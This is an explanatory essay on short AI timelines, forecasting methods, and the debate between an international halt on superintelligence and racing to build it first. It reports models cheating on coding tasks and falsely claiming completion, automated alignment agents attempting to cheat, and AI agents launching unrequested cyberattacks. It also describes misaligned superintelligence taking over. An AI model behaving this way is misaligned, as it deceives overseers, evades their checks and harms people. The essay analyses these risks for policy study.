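# From Short AI Timelines to an International Halt on Superintelligence Development

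## What is being called for, and how soon is superintelligence expected?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to military planning. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and many forecasters expect one of them to succeed within about ten years, a view known as short timelines. People who hold this view disagree sharply about policy. Some conclude that their own country should try to build superintelligence first, which is usually called racing. Others conclude that every country must stop trying to build it, under an agreement that the parties can verify and enforce, while existing AI systems stay in use.

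Engineers train a modern AI system rather than programming it line by line. An automated process adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Training uses computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from thousands of specialised chips running together. People in the field measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each called a FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a four followed by twenty-four zeros.

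Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. Engineers cannot write a goal directly into a system because its weights come from training rather than design. Nobody knows how to align systems far more capable than people.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. Those systems produce better AI, which can then do the research better still, and Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A forecast of automated AI research is therefore a forecast of when the final stage before superintelligence begins, not of when superintelligence arrives.

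### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for a stop reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A short preamble lists the worries behind the demand, which range from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

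The range of signatories is unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave the total in October 2025 as almost 65,000, which its headline rounds up. By July 2026 the counter stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so most people signed in the first weeks.

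Signatures on a website are weak evidence of public opinion at large, but the institute also commissioned a poll of US adults. In it, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed based on the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That seems to overstate the result, since a person can dislike unregulated development without having a view about a race.

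The Statement gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence and refers only to the companies' goal of building it "in the coming decade". It includes no treaty text, no method for checking that anyone has stopped and no penalty for continuing. It also does not specify that the prohibition must be international. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who understands it that way can sign it and still reject nearly every further step in the case for a worldwide halt.

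According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the text gave no detail on how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is reasonable, but it implies that the text itself lacks them, so anyone who wants to know what a prohibition would involve has to look elsewhere.

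### The groups that supply the rest

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement in November 2025, which Scher and colleagues present and defend.

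*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues for developing powerful AI tools that people control and against building autonomous systems that could replace humans.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbies legislators for binding limits on superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and asks governments for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

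The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produces many of the forecast dates that others quote. Its policy position differs from MIRI's. According to Axios' *First look*, the group's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a US-China "verified slowdown", with development continuing at a limited pace.

### The dates the advocates rely on

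Scher and colleagues give no date of their own for superintelligence. They write that many people expect it soon, and cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Superintelligence would come somewhat later. The range comes from a 2025 forecast whose first author, Eli Lifland, belongs to the AI Futures Project, so the dates MIRI cites and the project's own dates are largely the same evidence and should not be counted twice.

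In the project's own 2026 scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody slowed down. The project's regular forecasts cover three separate milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is slightly short of superintelligence as defined above, which requires substantially surpassing the best experts.

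These forecasts have swung a good deal since early 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI research automates itself during 2027 and superintelligence follows. Many readers took the title for the forecast. The team later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had slipped to 2028 before publication, and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

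By September 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for general human-level AI later, to 2029. He did so partly because of an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were working faster. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further revision, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that real progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

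Forecasts began to move earlier again in the spring. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Both also moved their medians for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier.

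The newest revision is the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

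### How the forecasts are made

For a long time the project's main input was METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI systems coding tasks sorted by how long each takes a human, and finds the length beyond which a system usually fails. That length had been doubling about every six months when Kokotajlo spoke to Rodriguez, and by April 2026 he and Lifland judged that it was doubling every four months or a little more. Forecasters extend this trend until it reaches tasks long enough to imply full automation, but the method is weak because nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be.

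In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore began to favour a second measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The time remaining is then

T × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)],

where T is the doubling time, U₀ the uplift today and U₁ the uplift at which coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo's median guesses were five months for T, 2 for U₀ and 20 for U₁. That makes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. But Kokotajlo also treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on present uplift. Put 1.04 in place of 2 and the same sum gives almost nine doublings and a date in 2030. An uncertainty about how much faster programmers work *today* shifts the answer by two years.

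The full model adds the feedback from automated research, a third measure based on AI companies' revenue, and a final adjustment by judgement. Lifland, for instance, moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Since August, all the forecasts have explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Because they describe what happens without a treaty, a successful halt would not show that they had been wrong.

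The change in November was a new measurement by METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of reaching that level by November was below 4%. They then ran several extrapolations, with central dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

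Most of those methods rely on figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of them extrapolates from what staff report about their own productivity, a kind of report that METR's 2025 experiment showed to be unreliable. The forecasters warn that they wrote in haste, and they could not settle on why their previous model had failed. Still, METR's finding comes from outsiders who spent months investigating, and it is far better evidence of acceleration than anyone had in 2025.

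### Who disagrees, and by how much

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, mostly by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year.

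The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Objections came quickly, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) begins with one from a reader who uses AI at work every day and reported seeing nothing like this.

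Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with much longer timelines, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but this is not directly comparable with the project's 2027 figure because full automation covers more than automated AI research.

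There is no consensus on when superintelligence will arrive. When the Statement came out, Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, noted that experts disagreed even about whether current technology could reach it. The recent record favours people with shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, while AI company leaders were the main group to expect slightly faster progress than occurred. Eighteen months of benchmarks and products cannot settle whether automated research will lead to runaway progress, which is where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. They did agree that the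 gap between 20% and 50% is not very large, and that the world needs a plan at either figure.

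## How does a forecast of a few years lead to a worldwide halt?

Whether a forecast of superintelligence within a few years supports racing or stopping depends on further claims about alignment, other countries and how well anyone can see danger coming. Scher and colleagues make those claims in different parts of their paper. Arranged in order, the claims form a chain of seven premises with three separate conclusions: development should stop, it should stop everywhere, and it should stop now.

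| | Premise | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence may arrive within years. | Stopping, and stopping now |
| 2 | Nobody will have solved alignment by then. | Stopping |
| 3 | A misaligned superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. | Stopping everywhere |
| 4 | Even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. | Stopping |
| 5 | A country that stops alone gains little time. | Stopping everywhere |
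| 6 | Nobody can predict dangerous capabilities well enough to stop at the last moment. | Stopping now |
| 7 | Delay makes a halt harder to police. | Stopping now |

MIRI's treaty proposal depends on all three conclusions, but someone can accept one without the others. They might want to stop superintelligence development but think a national ban is enough, or want a worldwide ban but think governments have ten years to prepare it.

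### Why stop at all?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that alignment will remain unsolved. They offer "general intuitions", and their main evidence is that developers have failed at much easier versions of the problem. Users can still bypass the safeguards on leading models with carefully worded requests, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

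More recent figures support the same conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the developers' own tests of recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task.

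This is good evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but it does not show that better ones will come too late. A company may also tolerate a flaw in a chatbot that it would work much harder to remove from a more dangerous system. Scher and colleagues predict that the hardest alignment problems will appear only when systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, but nobody can test this prediction safely.

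The 10% threshold lets them leave the premise without a full proof. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that a risk of that size is already unacceptable. A reader can therefore support a halt without sharing MIRI's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. By this reasoning, someone who is 85% confident that developers will solve alignment in time, and who expects extinction if they don't, should still support a halt. They then only have to defend the much easier claim that nobody can be more than 90% sure of success.

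Scher and colleagues justify the threshold by comparing AI with other industries, where governments impose stringent precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. For a world of eight billion, that means roughly a one-in-several-thousand chance of several thousand deaths. The comparison conveys the size of the risk, but it supports precautions more directly than it supports a ban. Regulators allowed nuclear power stations, for example, but required the operators to show that the stations were safe enough.

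Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology. But they argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, so there is no safety standard for a developer to meet. Until there is one, requiring developers to show that a superintelligence is safe before they build it amounts to a ban.

The 10% figure is fairly uncertain. In the cited 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so most gave less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10–25%, but for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", a broader category than extinction. All of these are personal judgements, with no record of accidents to base them on. I doubt this matters much to the argument, since a person who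 finds a 10% chance of extinction intolerable is unlikely to be comfortable with 3%.

A better objection is that a halt carries risks too. Scher and colleagues write that the world would go without some beneficial AI, governments would gain powers they could abuse, and the United States would give up its lead. The agreement might also fail. If secret projects continued and a halt cut the risk of extinction only from 10% to 8%, the benefit to weigh against those drawbacks would be two percentage points rather than ten. That would still save 160 million lives on average, but judging whether a halt is worthwhile requires some estimate of how well it would work, as well as of the size of the risk.

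### Why everyone has to stop

Unlike most weapons, which serve the state that owns them, a superintelligence that its makers cannot control would serve nobody. Scher and colleagues describe two ways it could cause extinction, and the location of the data centre makes no difference to either. The superintelligence might kill people deliberately, for example to prevent them from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that takes no account of human survival.

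Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early draft of the treaty, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner a strategic advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. A government that expects to lose control therefore has a selfish reason to stop its own project, while one that is confident of keeping control sees an ordinary arms race.

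The number of projects also matters, because one failure is enough. To take an invented example, if five projects each had an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real projects use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent and the total would be lower, but it would still exceed the risk from any one of them. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop a different company or country from going ahead without it.

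Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They base these estimates on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and kept both figures in the version of their paper they presented at a 2026 conference.

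More recent data suggest that the first figure is too high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model matched its score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. If three months is the right figure, an American pause would gain only half as much time as MIRI assumed.

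However, Raschka's 93 days are the gap between open and proprietary models, which is not quite the same as China's distance from the United States. The best open model happens to be Chinese, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The number also rises by one every day until somebody releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which would make the gap only 52 days.

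Other features of the method make the American lead look too small. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months. Any estimate from 2 to 10 months is defensible.

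None of these measurements shows what would happen if the leader stopped. Chinese companies might be close behind partly because they train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. If so, an American halt would slow them too. 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, that this suspicion grew when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and Chinese developers then released little of note for two months. 佘 regards Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. One model is weak evidence, because nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences work.

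Scher and colleagues caution that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's best systems to superintelligence. The months gained by a pause therefore have to be compared with the time alignment needs. If alignment takes decades, it hardly matters whether the United States would gain three months or ten. But if it takes one more year, ten months would be very valuable, and stopping without other countries would look much less futile.

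Aguirre reaches the same conclusion from the racers' incentives. Once a race has begun, it can end in only four ways: an agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. As long as one party is committed to racing, the others feel they have to keep going. Aguirre suggests that the way out is for them to realise that nobody can win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about nuclear war.

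### Why not pause later?

A cautious government might accept all of this and still want to continue development for now. New models bring benefits, and none has yet caused a catastrophe. The government could negotiate an agreement in advance and bring it into force when the danger becomes clear.

Scher and colleagues reply that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 talk, Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. The recent forecasts are consistent with this, since well-informed people moved their dates by years within a few months, first later and then earlier.

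The argument needs only a substantial chance that superintelligence will arrive early, not a reliable date. The difficulty of predicting dangerous capabilities seems to conflict with the first premise, the forecast that superintelligence is a few years away, but people who are very uncertain about the date should not rule out early arrival.

Stopping before a dangerous system exists is also more practical. Once it exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as police training, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. If the system can do AI research, it may also find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a great deal on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

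Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. As Miotti recounts, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because the model was so good at cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency said Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had to disable both. The episode shows that developers can notice a dangerous capability and hold a model back. But Anthropic had already trained the model by then, so the only option left was to restrict its use.

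Delay also makes a halt harder to police. Companies keep installing AI chips that inspectors would eventually have to find. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand the military importance of superintelligence. Miotti warns that within a few years the necessary resources could become too small to monitor.

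However, a treaty in five years could have better monitoring tools than a treaty today. In the talk, Scher says that research on monitoring how people use AI chips is at an early stage and that current chips are not secure enough to report reliably on their own use. So the premise depends on whether chips and algorithms spread faster than monitoring improves. MIRI gives good reasons to think they will, but no estimate of either rate that would settle the question.

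### What the forecast contributes

An invented example helps to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the other premises. Suppose that safety work needs between 5 and 25 more years, and that superintelligence arrives in 2 to 7 years. All dates within each range are equally likely, and the two are independent. Safety work can then be ready first only if it takes less than 7 years and superintelligence takes more than 5. Even within that overlap, it comes first only half the time. The chance is

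(2/20) × (2/5) × (1/2) = 2%.

Now suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 27 years from now. Safety work takes 15 years on average, so the chance that it is finished before superintelligence arrives is (27 − 15) / 25, or 48%. Under the short forecast, by contrast, safety work would almost certainly not be finished in time.

The same example shows what would happen if a halt delayed superintelligence by a fixed number of years while safety work continued at the same pace.

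| Invented case | Superintelligence arrives in | Safety work is ready first |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2–7 years | 2% |
| Five-year halt | 7–12 years | 22.5% |
| Ten-year halt | 12–17 years | 47.5% |
| Twenty-year halt | 22–27 years | 95.5% |
| No halt, long and uncertain timeline | 2–27 years | 48% |

Scher and colleagues argue similarly for an agreement that could last decades. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how difficult alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders end it early if alignment turned out to be easier. They also expect leaders to want at least some years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

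In the example, longer timelines weaken both the case for stopping and its urgency. Safety work has a far better chance of being ready in time, but superintelligence still comes first 52% of the time. Even if unfinished safety work led to extinction in only one in five of those cases, the risk of extinction would be just above 10%.

The case for a halt depends mostly on the chance that superintelligence arrives early. Someone certain that it was exactly 23 years away could expect a 90% chance that safety work would be ready in time without a halt. Someone who thought it equally likely to arrive in any year, starting 2 years from now, would have to spread the possible dates across 130 years to reach the same 90%. A sceptic therefore weakens the argument much more by ruling out the next decade than by saying the date is unknown.

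The case for a *worldwide* halt hardly depends on timelines. A misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to other countries in 2050 as in 2030. The case for stopping now is mixed, because if superintelligence arrives later, there is more time to negotiate but also more time for chips to spread.

### Could AI do the alignment work?

The example assumes that progress towards superintelligence doesn't affect the speed of safety research. Many people at AI companies would reject this. If AI systems can soon do the work of AI researchers, they could also work on alignment, so the same progress that brings superintelligence closer would help make it safe. If AI made safety research five times as fast from the start, the research in the example would take 1 to 5 years instead of 5 to 25. The chance that it was ready before superintelligence would rise from 2% to almost 78% without a halt.

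Scher and colleagues concede that this plan might work if the companies had a detailed version of it and behaved much more cautiously than they do now, but they still call it "an irresponsible gamble". The first AI systems that match human researchers may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. The early systems may also be misaligned. Researchers would then have to get useful work out of systems not inclined to do it, and would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

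When MIRI published this reply in November 2025, there was little direct evidence either way. There is now some in favour of automation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a miniature version of the problem of supervising a system more capable than oneself. A weak model trains a stronger one, and the score is

(result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's best possible performance − weak model's performance).

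A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97.

The result is less impressive outside the original task. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The agents also tried to cheat. On a coding task where the strong model had to judge whether a program was correct, one agent found that it could run the program and read off the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts. It had chosen the problem because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

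A second study, published in August, came closer to practical alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train specific faults, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods reduced all ten of the faults studied and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it sets their best methods against ideas that the humans had only one attempt at. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

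Both studies used tasks on which a test chosen in advance shows whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the decisive parts of alignment research lack such a test. Researchers cannot put a superintelligence in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they must study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They must also combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate of whether the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

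Combining evidence is especially risky because the sources may share flaws. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they share a single flaw. Copies of one AI model have the same weights and training data, so they are more likely to share flaws than a varied group of people. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are those that human reviewers tend to miss.

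This strengthens MIRI's reply considerably. Scher and colleagues worried about automated researchers that were too weak or secretly hostile. Bowkis and colleagues describe how competent and well-behaved ones could still lead people to release a dangerous system in the belief that it was safe. They argue only that automated alignment could fail this way, and they name two research directions that might prevent it. But under the 10% threshold, defenders of automation have to show that it will very probably succeed, and two studies of well-defined tasks fall far short of showing that.

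The same difficulty complicates a halt. Bowkis and colleagues say that human alignment research also contains undetected errors, and that the field lacks the safe trial and error that other sciences use to correct themselves. Twenty extra years would give people time to find mistakes, but they still could not test a superintelligence safely at the end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have built up a track record over years and agreed on methods. Researchers can agree and still be wrong, so the 95.5% in the example above is too optimistic, because it assumes that people know when safety work is finished.

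Some automated alignment research could continue during a halt. MIRI's agreement would keep existing AI systems in use, including the agents in the two Anthropic studies, as long as their experiments stayed within its limits on training and research. But researchers would forgo the help of more capable successors.

### The same argument from Aguirre and Miotti

Aguirre starts from a similar forecast. In March 2025 he cited predictions that gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence within one to two years and 50% within two to five, though the definitions vary. His argument relies much less on alignment than MIRI's. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if developers could make AI do exactly what they wanted. Controllable superintelligence would still threaten every state that did not own it, and this could start a war.

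He also doubts that people could ever control a superintelligence, and compares the attempt to a fern trying to run General Motors. He uses the same image against automated alignment. The fern persuades a first-year pupil to look after it, the pupil writes instructions for a second-year pupil, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but the company would serve the fern only if its leaders happened to care about ferns. The analogy assumes that intentions get lost on the way up, which is the point in dispute.

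Aguirre does not need a 10% threshold because he regards loss of control as extremely likely. Readers who think catastrophe is possible but improbable will find MIRI's version easier to accept, while those who expect alignment to succeed but fear what governments would do with an obedient superintelligence will prefer Aguirre's.

Miotti gives no date for superintelligence. He says that no technical solution is in sight, that one company's success would not restrain the others, and that monitoring is possible today because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres large enough to see from space. His deadline is the point at which monitoring stops being possible. If superintelligence were twenty years away but cheap hardware made secret development possible in five, governments would still have only five years to act. His argument therefore avoids most disputes about timelines,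 but it depends far more on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to build.

Miotti also wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home while it works towards an international agreement. MIRI estimates that a national ban would delay superintelligence by only months if other countries did not follow.

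## Why not try to build it first?

Someone who doubts that all countries will ever stop together can still want to race, even if they believe that superintelligence is a few years away, that it might kill everyone, and that rivals would soon overtake a country that stopped alone. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it seems better for a careful democracy to build it first, with enough of a lead to do it safely.

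### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, then the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even be enough against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers.

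He expects China to compete seriously once its leaders understand what is at stake. China can build power stations faster than the United States, and its spies could steal the key algorithms or trained model weights from poorly guarded American companies. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence would never lose power, because robotic soldiers and police would not mutiny.

Aschenbrenner agrees with the halt advocates about much of the danger. He warns that a close race would force both sides to abandon caution, so he wants the United States to have a large lead. He argues that a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at the critical moment to work on safety, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

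Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understand superintelligence well enough to fear it will also understand that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. He contrasts a treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater would have gained little by building some more. Disarmament to zero would have been far less stable, because the first cheater would have had the only arsenal. An AI halt looks more like disarmament to zero. That comparison is hard to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on distrusting China in particular. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits on who may build the technology in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

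Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a related case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), a strategy he named the "entente". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm US national security, whatever one thinks about the ethics.

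In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that most American politicians wanted a more general technological advantage over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

### Where the two authors stand in 2026

Amodei's position has changed a lot this year. In January, his *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to enforce a deal with them. He proposed instead to deny them chips, which would give the democracies a buffer of a few years. They could spend some of that time building AI more carefully. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained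 how a coalition of democracies might grow. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, withhold both from adversaries and gradually admit any country that met their standards.

By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that compliance can be verified. He does not call this a halt, but he thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

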